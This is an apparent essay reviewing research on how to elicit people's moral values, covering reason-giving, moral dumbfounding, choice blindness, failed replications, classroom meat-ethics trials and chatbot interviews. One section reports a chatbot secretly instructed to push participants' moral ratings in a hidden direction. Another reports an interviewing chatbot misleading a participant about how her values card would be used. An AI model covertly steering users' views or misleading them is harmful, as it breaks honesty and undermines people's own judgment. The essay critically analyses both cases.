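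The last two experiments added a two-minute wait. Waiting by itself made no difference in either case. In the switch case, ratings fell when people read opposing arguments and fell further when they then waited two minutes, from about 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale in the third experiment and from 4.3 to 3.7 in the fourth. Waiting before reading the arguments did not have this added effect. The extra time seems to have been useful only when people had something new to think about, which may help explain why plain delays so often have no effect.

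These experiments don't quite show what happens when people argue against themselves. Corral and Rutchick did not ask participants for their own view first, so an argument "against" the common answer would have matched what some of its readers already believed. Participants also chose from arguments the researchers had written. Still, if people mostly think of reasons on their own side, simply asking for reasons will leave out much of what might change their minds. An interviewer could instead ask for the best reason someone might have to disagree with them.

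People may not notice the gap themselves. In *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran et al., 2025), 40 people wrote to a chatbot about a major decision, such as whether to have children or move to another city. The chatbot introduced the topic and encouraged detail but otherwise stayed passive. Participants thought their reflections were broader and deeper than the researchers' measurements suggested. The researchers could measure only what people typed, and some may have thought of more than they wrote, but a procedure that uses only written reasons would miss those thoughts too.

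### Reasons for holding a value

All of these studies concerned particular acts. *Values as Truisms*, a 1998 paper by the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson, concerns values themselves. Maio and Olson suspected that many values are truisms, beliefs that almost everyone accepts and hardly anyone has to defend. If so, a person might sincerely rate honesty or equality as very important and still have little to say about why.

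In one set of experiments, people who analysed their reasons for holding certain values changed their ratings of how important those values were. The effect did not appear when the researchers had first given people material that supported the values. This suggests that people changed their ratings because they looked for supporting arguments and found few.

Failing to think of an argument for honesty within a few minutes is not a good reason to care less about it, so the change in ratings does not necessarily mean that the original ones were shallow or that the new ones are better. The person may have learned the value from their parents, or from being lied to, and never have needed to put it into words. A researcher who records only the second rating may be measuring how articulate people are. It would be safer to keep both ratings and ask the person why their rating changed.

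### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Timothy Wilson and his colleagues had already found that explaining a preference can distort it. In a 1991 experiment with Jonathan Schooler, students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked from very good to poor. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11.

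This might only show that the students' tastes had moved away from the experts', and there are no such experts on what a person should value. Two other experiments are more worrying, because they compared people's answers with what those people later felt or did. In one, students chose a poster to take home. Those who had thought about their reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and a few weeks later they were less happy with their choice. In the other, people rated their relationship with the person they were dating. Ratings from people who had analysed their reasons first were worse at predicting whether the couple would still be together months later.

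Wilson's explanation is that people do not fully know what causes their feelings. When asked for reasons, they give ones that are plausible and easy to put into words, then adopt the attitude those reasons seem to support. It is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting is beautiful, so people asked for reasons favor the humorous poster more than they otherwise would.

Ng and colleagues' results could be another case of this, since "killing is wrong" is easy to say. But "five is more than one" is just as easy to say, and thinking about reasons did not reliably make people more sensitive to consequences. Moral judgments also differ from tastes, such as liking a jam, which need no explanation. People who call an act wrong usually expect to be able to give some reason, and may reasonably reconsider if they can't.

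Wilson also found less disruption among people who knew more about what they were judging, much as Maio and Olson found that ratings held steady when people had support for their values. Asking for reasons is therefore probably riskiest on subjects a person has never thought about, which may also be the subjects an interviewer most wants them to reflect on. Asking again a few weeks later would at least show whether the change had lasted. An interviewer could also ask about actual experiences before asking for reasons, so that the answer depends less on what is easy to say in general terms.

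### People who cannot give a reason

The original study of moral dumbfounding was small, and Haidt and his colleagues reported it in an unpublished manuscript. But if people's stated reasons have as little to do with their verdicts as the responses to the Julie and Mark story suggest, researchers would learn little about someone's values by asking for reasons.

In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman argued that most of these people do have reasons. Many participants in their studies did not believe the story's claim that the incest caused no harm. Others thought incest is wrong whether or not it harms anybody, which is also a reason, though an interviewer who asks only about harm will not count it. Participants could be steered into looking dumbfounded and would later take back what they had said. After accounting for participants' beliefs about harm and norms, the researchers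 estimated that almost no one was truly dumbfounded.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that ticking a reason on a list does not show that a person's verdict depends on it. They looked for people who also mentioned the reason without help and applied it consistently to other situations. Few did so with reasons about harm, and dumbfounding reappeared under these stricter rules. But the rules may be too strict, because people often apply real concerns inconsistently. For example, someone who worries about harm within a family may not worry about every other risk.

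A larger study suggests that distraction can also keep people from giving reasons. In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), which had 1,686 participants, people occupied with another task gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but their judgments did not change. So someone who can't give a reason while distracted may be able to give one when they have enough attention to spare. Their judgments also seem not to have depended on having a reason ready.

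An interviewer therefore shouldn't dismiss a judgment just because the person can't defend it on the spot. A fluent defence also doesn't prove that the stated reason produced the judgment. Changing the facts would be a better test. If someone says the incest was wrong because of the risk of pregnancy, the interviewer can ask about a couple who cannot have children. If the person still says it is wrong, the risk of pregnancy was at most part of the reason. To avoid the mistake that Royzman and his colleagues identified, the interviewer should also check that the person believes the new facts.

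### Defending an answer one did not give

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's own choice has been switched. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg demonstrated it with moral opinions in 2012. They gave 160 people a paper survey asking how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current issues. A concealed strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that people's ratings of them expressed the opposite opinion. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 per cent failed to notice at least one of the two changes. Many argued clearly and coherently for the position they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

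Some of them may have trusted the paper more than their memory, which is usually reasonable. Others may have had no firm opinion and sincerely seen merit in both sides. Either way, their arguments were not evidence of what they had thought when they filled in the survey. A procedure that reads a person's view back to them and asks "Is this right?" could have the same problem, because people may agree with a wrong summary and then explain convincingly why they hold that view. It would be better to hide the summary, ask the original question again in different words, and see whether the answers match.

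In a later paper (2018), Strandberg and his colleagues found that these mistakes can last. They secretly reversed some of people's answers about political issues, then asked one group only to confirm the altered answers and another group to give arguments for them as well. People corrected about half of the changes. When asked again a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. If an interviewer misunderstands someone and then asks for their reasons, the person may end up holding the view the interviewer wrote down by mistake.

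## Showing people arguments

People mostly think of reasons on their own side, so a researcher may ask them for counterarguments or show them arguments written by someone else. Showing them arguments can raise considerations they would never have thought of, but it also gives the researcher a lot of influence over what they conclude.

The arguments may come from the researcher, a published article, or a chatbot that composes them during a conversation. They may support one side or both, and if they support both, the participant has to read one side first. The researcher also has to decide whether to ask for a judgment before showing any arguments. Asking first lets the researcher see who changed their mind, but it gives people a position to defend. Some arguments are counterexamples to a principle the participant has just stated, a method from reflective-equilibrium questioning.

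### Strong and weak arguments

*Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) reports two experiments on whether reflection changes moral judgments. In the first, which did not use arguments, participants solved three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test either before or after judging three dilemmas. The researchers expected that working on puzzles with tempting wrong answers would make people more reflective in the next task.

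One dilemma was a version of the footbridge case. In the others, a submarine captain could shoot a dying crewman so that the oxygen would last for the rest of the crew, and a mother could smother her crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. People who had done the puzzles first found these actions more acceptable, rating them 3.77 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.25 (*p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.43). Within that group, those who solved more puzzles also gave higher ratings.

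Most attempts to repeat this have failed. Pereira (2024) describes several in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene*. Attie and Knobe, with about 300 people, found averages of 3.19 and 2.99, a difference that was not significant. Fereday found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Paxton and his colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with another dilemma, but the test they reported seems to have involved only 17 people.

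Pereira's own replication used new puzzles because many people who take online surveys already know the old ones. The main analysis left out everyone who had solved none of the puzzles. Among the remaining 160 participants, those who did the puzzles first gave slightly lower ratings (2.74 compared with 2.96, *p* = 0.26). With all 241 participants included, the puzzles-first group gave slightly higher ratings. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is weak evidence either way because the direction of the result depends on the exclusion rule, and the original study had excluded 39 per cent of its participants. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 2012 findings and records both as failures.

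In the second experiment, 142 participants read the story of Julie and Mark, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. According to the strong argument, disgust at incest probably evolved because the children of siblings were less likely to survive. Julie and Mark used two kinds of contraception, so that danger was absent and disgust alone could not justify condemning them. According to the weak argument, sex is the ultimate expression of love, so more sex between brothers and sisters would mean more love in the world.

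Some participants answered immediately and others after two minutes. Which argument they had read made almost no difference among those who answered immediately, but the strong argument was more persuasive among those who waited. This looked like good evidence that people can reason their way past a gut reaction if they have a decent argument and time to think about it.

Statisticians call a pattern like this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on another. Here it is

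(strong − weak, after two minutes) − (strong − weak, with no wait),

where each term is an average acceptability rating. The interaction in the original experiment was small and accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment twice with students in the Czech Republic, after publicly registering their plans. An earlier working paper on the first replication, Sýkora, Herec and colleagues' *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, gives the average ratings of its 347 participants on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable):

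| | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The interaction is 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.01, which is practically zero (*p* = 0.97). The researchers had planned a sample large enough to give them a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original. The second replication, with 717 participants, also found no interaction. Argument strength had a significant but very small effect this time, and the effect was no larger among people who had waited.

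Herec and colleagues conclude that the interaction either does not exist or depends on the sample or the setting. The setting could have mattered because the students in the first replication answered on their phones in a lecture hall, where some may have been wary of calling incest acceptable even though the researchers had seated them apart. These students were also much more disapproving than the original participants, and 121 of the 347 chose the lowest possible rating. Sýkora and colleagues suggest that people with such firm opinions may be hard to persuade.

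The claim that people need time to appreciate a strong argument therefore has little support beyond the original 142 participants. A weaker claim remains, that a better argument may move people slightly more than a worse one. Corral and Rutchick did find that a two-minute wait added to the effect of opposing arguments in the switch case, so time may help with some arguments about some cases. But they did not compare strong arguments with weak ones.

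Even the original result would not have shown that the strong argument changed anyone's mind. Both arguments were in defense of the siblings, and there was no control group that read no argument. The weak argument was that brothers and sisters who don't want to have sex should try it at least once, which might well put readers off. If it did, the ratings could differ between the two arguments even if the strong one persuaded nobody.

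The strong argument also replies to only one objection, about disgust and pregnancy, but many people who condemn Julie and Mark are worried about other kinds of harm. In experiments by Stanley and co-authors (2019) on similar taboo cases, drawing attention to harms that could have happened, but did not, made people's judgments more severe. So people do respond to reasons in these cases, at least reasons about harm. An argument may fail because it answers a concern the reader doesn't have.

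### Arguments after a first decision

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then showed one group reasons for the option they had chosen, another group reasons for the other option, and a third group both. Everyone rated the reasons and then decided again.

In all three groups, most people kept their first decision. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. The first decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did.

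The reasons may not have caused all of the few changes. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people judged the same dilemmas on several occasions. Most changes between the first two occasions did not last, and participants attributed only a small proportion of them to further thought or discussion. The group that read only supporting reasons is therefore a useful baseline, because nothing they read gave them a reason to switch.

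Stanley and colleagues attribute people's resistance partly to biased evaluation, since participants rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than the reasons against it. This is plausible, but someone who chose an option because the reasons for it seemed better would give the same ratings without any bias. Having some people rate the reasons before deciding would help show whether committing to a choice raises their ratings of the reasons that support it.

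Someone who keeps their first answer hasn't necessarily failed to reflect. They may have thought the question through long ago or may just be stubborn, and the final decision cannot show which.

### Arguments in the classroom

A few lines on a screen may not be enough to change anyone's mind. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), tried something closer to ordinary teaching with 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, and discussed it for 50 minutes in small groups. The others read and discussed an article about giving to charity. Students could also watch a video on their topic at home, and the meat group's video included footage from factory farms.

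In a questionnaire about a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Students might have agreed just because they thought their teachers wanted them to, so the researchers also examined 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

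Among the researchers, Cokelet and Singer had expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change. This was partly because philosophy professors report eating about as much meat as other professors, even though they are more likely to say that eating it is wrong.

It is much less clear that the argument caused the change. The teaching assistants who led the discussions chose their own topics, and all those who taught the meat sessions were vegetarians. They knew the researchers' hypotheses, and some told students about their own diets. About a third of the students in the meat group said they had watched the video, and another quarter had started it. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel thinks social influence probably mattered most, then the emotional effect of the video, then rational argument. His co-authors think reason may have played a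 larger part.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021) reports a second trial, designed to separate some of these influences. This time the teaching assistants had a variety of diets, and only half of the discussions began with the factory-farm video. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students, whom they compared with 226 students not taking the courses. Among the 113, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent, and from 51 to 42 per cent for larger purchases. Vegetarian teachers are therefore less likely to explain the whole effect. But these figures combine students who saw the video with students who did not, and all of them had discussed the subject with classmates.

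The change may also be temporary. Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimate that the effect in their first trial lasted at least several weeks. They also describe a study by Jalil and colleagues, in which economics students learned about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of the students' campus meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year.

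The receipts are good evidence that more changed than the students' questionnaire answers, but they don't show that students had discovered what they really valued. Advertising also changes what people buy. Suppose two students stop buying chicken. One has always hated cruelty to animals and has just learned how farmers raise chickens. The other admires the teaching assistant and wants to be more like them. Their receipts would look the same, although only the first student has found out what an existing value implies.

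The trials were not designed to tell these students apart. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it favour eating less factory-farmed meat, so any effect of good reflection should go in one direction. The required reading also gave only one side, though the discussions covered both. This is a sensible way to test whether teaching affects behaviour, but someone who wanted to know what the students valued could not assume which way they ought to move.

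### A chatbot with a target

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, went further by explicitly instructing a chatbot to change people's answers. Their 53 participants, mostly students in Hong Kong, read eight short scenes, such as a judge taking a case in which his friend is the defendant, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. For each scene, they rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. The chatbot discussed the scene itself in four of these conversations and a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs, in the other four.

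In the moral conversations, the chatbot always argued against the person's first rating. If the rating was above 5, it argued for more leniency, citing things like the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for a stricter judgment, citing foreseeable harm, duties and the people affected. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions were never to reveal the direction.

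Of the 53 participants, 47 rated the scenes again 14 to 16 days later. The average ratings were:

| Conversation | Before | Immediately after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Average ratings moved about 1.25 points towards strictness straight after conversations favouring strictness, and half a point towards leniency straight after those favouring leniency. They did not change significantly after the neutral conversations.

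Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, some of the change could be regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, whatever happens in between. This wouldn't show in the neutral row of the table, which averages high and low ratings together, so that their movements cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral scenes by whether the first rating was high or low. Ratings in neither group had changed significantly straight after the conversation, so regression does not seem to explain the immediate effect.

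The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Over the following two weeks, ratings of the neutral scenes that had started high also fell, while ratings of the scenes on which the chatbot had argued for leniency stayed about the same. The researchers interpret this as lasting persuasion, but it also means that the difference between the two groups had begun to shrink. Measuring how much of the effect remained would require comparing the total change from the first rating to the last for scenes that started at similar levels. The check for regression compared only the second and third ratings. The researchers also say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings immediately after the conversation and at follow-up did not differ significantly.

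The results also don't seem to show that the chatbot changed people's values. Participants rated particular scenes, and the researchers had chosen scenes that people found moderately immoral. In a pilot study, people's average confidence in their judgments of these scenes ranged from about 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. Rawls would not have counted such hesitant judgments as considered. Participants also rated how much the person in each scene deserved punishment, and those ratings changed much less consistently. Someone who had come to care more about fairness or harm would probably have changed both ratings.

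The chatbot's instructions describe it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach". It restates the scene, asks for the reasons behind the rating, offers a comparison, sums up where it and the participant agree and differ, and ends with an open question. The stated aim is to move the rating and also to make it "more justified and more reflective". Much of this would suit an interviewer who wanted to know what the person thought. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. The researchers infer that people did not notice the persuasion, but people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to persuade them.

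### Eliciting a value or persuading someone of one

A polite, open-ended conversation can still be an attempt at persuasion. It is also not enough to ask whether the participant heard an argument, because someone who hears none has to rely on whatever comes to mind, which can distort the answer too.

A better question is whether the answer depends on what the interviewer wants. Suppose that a researcher takes people who gave the same first rating and randomly assigns them to interviewers who are aiming for a high rating or a low one. The amount of steering is then

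average final rating when the interviewer aims high − average final rating when the interviewer aims low.

If people who start at 6 finish at 7 with one kind of interviewer and at 5 with the other (invented figures), their final answers depend a good deal on the interviewer, who accounts for a 2-point gap. If both groups finish near the same rating, that rating more plausibly reflects the participants' own views. Teng and colleagues' experiment can't provide this comparison for most starting ratings, because the first rating determined the direction. Only people who started at exactly 5 got a direction at random.

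A small gap between the views people reach with different interviewers does not by itself show that a procedure is good. The gap would also be small if the interviewers said nothing and so conveyed no aim, or if people ignored every argument. A good procedure should also leave people able to respond to better arguments, which Paxton and colleagues tried to measure. Replications of their study suggest that this response can be very small, at least when the subject is incest.

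Arguing against someone's first answer can still be part of an honest interview. An interviewer might say, "I'm going to give you the best case against your view, and then you can tell me what's wrong with it." The participant then knows to look for what the interviewer has left out. Teng and colleagues' chatbot also took the opposing side, but it hid what it was doing and tried to change participants' final ratings.

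### How well the safeguards work

Showing arguments on both sides can make steering harder, and it would have been a clear improvement on the chatbot, which selected considerations to suit its target. But an equal number of arguments doesn't guarantee that the two sides are equally persuasive, or that a person considers both fairly. One side may have better arguments, or the researcher may have written that side's arguments better. Corral and Rutchick's evenly mixed list, for example, still moved people in one direction in the switch case. In Stanley and colleagues' study, people who saw reasons for both options usually stayed with the option they had already chosen. It might help to let people who hold each view write the arguments for it, and to check that readers find them about equally strong.

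Randomizing the order of arguments removes order effects from a group's average, but not from each person's answer. For example, if whichever argument comes last moves people one point in its direction, and half of the participants see each order, the average will be right but every person's answer will be off by a point. That is acceptable for estimating an average, but anyone who wants to know what one person values would do better to show the arguments side by side, or ask again later with the order reversed.

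The neutral conversations in Teng and colleagues' study show that rating a scene twice, with five minutes of friendly chat in between, does not by itself produce the change. But people who talked about cats and dogs did not spend those five minutes thinking about the scene, so some of the difference could come from reflection and some from the one-sided choice of considerations. A third chatbot could help to separate these. It would discuss the scene and ask for reasons as the persuasive one did, but with no target and with considerations on both sides. If people changed just as much after talking to it, and in the same directions, steering would not be the main explanation.

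Later endorsement is the most appealing safeguard because it leaves the decision to the participant. If people still accept their new answer after a few weeks, it seems more likely to be their own, but successful persuasion would also leave them agreeing with it. In the choice-blindness experiments, people's views could still lean towards a false answer a week after they had argued for it. Teng and colleagues' follow-up has the same limitation, since rating a scene again after two weeks doesn't show that participants approve of how their rating changed.

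Endorsement would be more informative if participants knew how the chatbot had tried to persuade them. The researcher could tell them which way it had been pushing, show them the considerations it had left out, and ask for a new rating. Some might return to their first answer, perhaps only because they resented being tricked. Others might say that the chatbot had still made a good point, and their new answer would have a better claim to being a considered view, even though it began with someone else's attempt to persuade them.

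## Interviewing people to write values cards

A chatbot can also interview someone without trying to move them towards a particular answer. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, built one that asks people about a moral question and then sums up one thing they value on a values card. It has no target rating, but it still chooses what to ask and how to summarise the answers, so it could influence the result in other ways.

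In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the interview and the theory behind it. They wanted to collect values from the public that could guide how AI systems answer difficult questions. A value can only guide a system if people can tell whether a given answer follows it, and this requirement explains much of the design.

### Slogans, rules and single words

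People asked about their values usually reply with goals, rules or slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues take examples from Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The comments that won support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people who vote for the second comment may disagree about what the right thing is.

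Single words have the same problem. Klingefjord (2024), in a talk also called *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, gives the example of honesty. One person trying to be honest notices how the words feel in their body and whether they can fully endorse them. Another worries that the listener will take their words more strongly than intended. A third backs up their statements with rigorous methods. All three would tick "honesty" in a survey, although they try to do different things.

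The paper contrasts several ways of describing what people want a chatbot to consider when a Christian girl asks it about having an abortion. The criteria in the last column come from participants in the trial.

| Preference | Rule | Single words | Criterion for choosing a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing abortion policies | "Pro-choice" | Freedom, agency | Does it encourage her to make her own choice, without imposing another agenda? |
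| Right-wing abortion policies | "Follow the word of the religious leader" | Authority, tradition | Does it help her find people with more wisdom and life experience? |

The two criteria are much easier to apply than the single words, and easier to combine. For example, a reply could encourage the girl to make up her own mind and suggest that she talk to her grandmother first.

Klingefjord and colleagues also object that slogans can be ideological, meaning that they aim to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. They think people often pick up such statements without having thought much about the issue. A value that someone has used in their own choices should be harder to pick up from a speech or social pressure, because a person learns what to look for only through practice.

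Someone who says "Abortion is murder" may be expressing a sincere moral judgment reached after years of thought, rather than repeating a slogan. Klingefjord and colleagues say that conflicts between values are often illusory because one of the "values" is really a slogan. Their argument comes close to the stipulation problem that Kneer and colleagues raised about reflection. If the definition of a value excludes the statements people disagree about most, some of the disagreement will disappear from the results even if nobody has changed their mind. An interviewer could avoid this by recording the judgment alongside the value.

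### What people pay attention to

Klingefjord and colleagues take their basic idea from the philosopher Charles Taylor. In a 1977 essay, Taylor argued that people use values as a language for evaluating their options, so that one option seems noble and another mundane. On this view, values are criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than instrumental reasons.

To make this definition usable in an interview, Klingefjord and colleagues use theories of how people search through options. A choice usually involves many smaller decisions to keep one option or drop another, and what a person notices affects which options they keep. An attentional policy is a criterion a person attends to when choosing. Asking people what they noticed should therefore reveal the criteria they used.

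Only some of these criteria are values. Suppose someone looking for a restaurant where they can reconnect with a close friend checks whether each place is open and whether it allows the intimacy they want. They care about opening hours only because they need somewhere to eat, so checking them is an instrumental policy. Intimacy is part of what they value in friendship, and paying attention to it is itself part of living well for them. Klingefjord and colleagues call this second kind of policy constitutive, and they define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that a person often uses together in the same kind of choice.

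Whether a policy is constitutive depends on the person. For example, two people advising a friend might both look for reliable medical facts. One wants the facts only so that the decision turns out well, while the other thinks facing the facts is part of being a good friend. Their lists would look identical, so the interviewer has to ask why each item matters. Klingefjord and colleagues admit the distinction is a bit vague.

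People may also be wrong about what they paid attention to, much as Wilson's participants seemed to be wrong about why they felt as they did. But someone describing an actual choice can at least check their answer against what they remember.

### How the interview works

Participants in the trial first picked one of three messages that someone might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The interviewing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

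The chatbot had four lines of questioning and could use one or more of them:

1. Similar choices. It usually began by asking what the person pays attention to when they choose by the value they are describing.
2. The good behind a rule. If the person gave a rule or slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule is there to protect, and what they notice when they decide that the rule is right.
3. Personal history. If they could not answer, it could ask about a time when they had lived by this value or a similar one.
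4. Role models. If no story came to mind, it could ask about someone they admire for living by the value, and what that person would pay attention to.

If someone said that ChatGPT should never tell people what to do, the chatbot interviewing them might ask what this rule protects. If they replied that people need room to make their own mistakes, it might ask when somebody last gave them that room and what they noticed.

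Once it had a list of attentional policies, the chatbot was supposed to check that they were constitutive. A separate prompt then turned them into a card with a title, a one-line summary and the list of policies. The participant could ask for changes until they were satisfied.

The system also looked for earlier cards that seemed to express the same value. One criterion for a match was that people following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things. If the system found a match, it showed the participant the earlier card instead of the new one, and the chatbot asked how well that card represented what they cared about.

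### One participant's interview

Klingefjord and colleagues claim that even someone who begins with a slogan like "Abortion is murder" can arrive at a values card, and they publish a full interview with a participant who held that view. She began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want. She wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder.

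The chatbot replied that she seemed to value life as sacred, and asked for a personal story. She answered with the commandment against killing. When it asked again for a difficult decision that her faith had guided, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian but would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She said she had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice.

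The chatbot asked what she noticed in such moments of reflection. She said she thinks about how others would feel, and remembered being scared and not fully considering the consequences of her actions. It then asked whether paying attention to these things opened up new possibilities. She said it would if she remembered to look to the Bible. Finally, it asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both.

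The resulting card was titled "Religious Adherence". According to its summary, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card listed four things to attend to: situations where those beliefs guide a decision, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

She said this was exactly right as long as the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their religion would go against her own. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. She still refused to accept it. When the chatbot asked whether the card would suit her own conversations with ChatGPT, she said it would, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the interview ended without a revised card.

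The interview drew out more than her opening statement. Her story about college shows how her view had changed, and she might never have mentioned it in a survey. But the card leaves out most of what she said, including her concern for how others would feel and her judgment about abortion. It also mentions loyalty and blessing, which she did not bring up. GPT-4 may have added these, or the system may have shown her a card originally written for someone else.

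The check for constitutive policies was also weak, at least in this conversation. Someone can value reading the Bible only because it makes them feel more confident, so her "yes" doesn't show that reading it is part of living well for her. A better question would have been whether she would still want to consult it if it left her less sure.

The chatbot's reassurance that the card was only about her is more troubling, because it was misleading. Klingefjord and colleagues collect cards so that the values in them can guide a model that other people use. *OpenAI x DFT Early Results*, a report on the same trial, describes the goal as a single model that works for people across ideological groups and cultures. She had raised a serious objection to the card's content, and the chatbot responded by changing what it was asking her to approve.

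Part of the difficulty comes from the opening question, which is about what ChatGPT should do. She could, without contradicting herself, want to follow her own religion but not want a chatbot to help everyone follow theirs. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person and for a language model may differ, and suggest that a modified interview might account for this.

In his talk, Klingefjord says that a card's list of policies is what matters and that its title and summary are not very important. This participant seems to have treated the summary as more important, since she objected to it and never discussed the four policies. "Religious Adherence" is also close to the kind of one-word value that the method was meant to replace.

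### What the trial found

The trial had 500 participants, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the work. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reported the first results in October 2023, and the paper about the trial appeared in 2024.

Almost all participants (97 per cent) finished with a values card. The median time was 15 minutes, including time spent comparing other people's values, so the interview alone must have been shorter. In a survey afterwards, 89.1 per cent said they felt well represented by the process.

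These figures are impressive for a conversation with a chatbot about such contentious subjects. People who began with an ideological statement felt no less well represented than the others. Klingefjord and colleagues had thought these people might see the interview as a dishonest attempt to convert them, and they take the result as a sign that slogans don't easily distort the cards. The result does suggest that the interview didn't alienate people with strong political views, but the same pattern would appear if most participants tend to approve a friendly summary of what they have said.

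For comparison, the researchers ran two studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a platform where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. People who had done the interview gave more favourable answers to all the relevant survey questions. Politeness alone is therefore a less likely explanation for their answers, since the Pol.is participants could have been polite too. But the Pol.is participants had not spent several minutes with an interviewer who took an interest in their lives, and may have felt less represented for that reason alone.

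Matching people to existing cards makes their approval harder to interpret. About 485 people got a card, but the final collection contained only 85 distinct cards. If it included every distinct card, around 400 people got one that the system had first written for someone else. 95 per cent of participants felt that their card represented them well. The matching may have been very good, or people may accept almost any sympathetic card on the right subject. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a card from a person who had said something quite different and counting how many accept it.

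Someone who sincerely approves a card may not have held that value before the interview. The card might describe something they have cared about for years, or they might have formed the value while answering the questions. They could also have adopted the chatbot's wording because it sounded better than their own, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended positions they had never taken. Klingefjord and colleagues report only questions asked after the process, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

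Participants also said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. This would be a good result if true, but it is also self-reported after the interview. A stronger study would have people rate a set of cards before and after the interview and include a control group. It could show how much the interview changed people's ratings, but not whether they had discovered a value they already held or acquired a new one.

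The main evidence for values cards still comes from the people who designed them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the interview as a way to filter out slogans and reveal the criteria underneath, but relies on the original paper for evidence that it does so. Other researchers have used language models to draw out people's values in different ways, and some of their methods would help test the cards.

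### Values inferred from ordinary chats

In the first stage of *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), twenty people in their twenties chatted with a bot called Day for a little over three weeks on average. The researchers instructed Day to talk like a good friend, and people told it about work, family, games and dinner. Day did not ask about their values. Participants also completed a standard questionnaire with 57 questions about 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature.

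A language model then used each person's chats to predict their answers on a scale from 1 to 6. It was exactly right 30.1 per cent of the time and within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Two people answering at random would give the same answer 17 per cent of the time and be within one point of each other 44 per cent of the time, so the model had learned something from the chats, but not a great deal.

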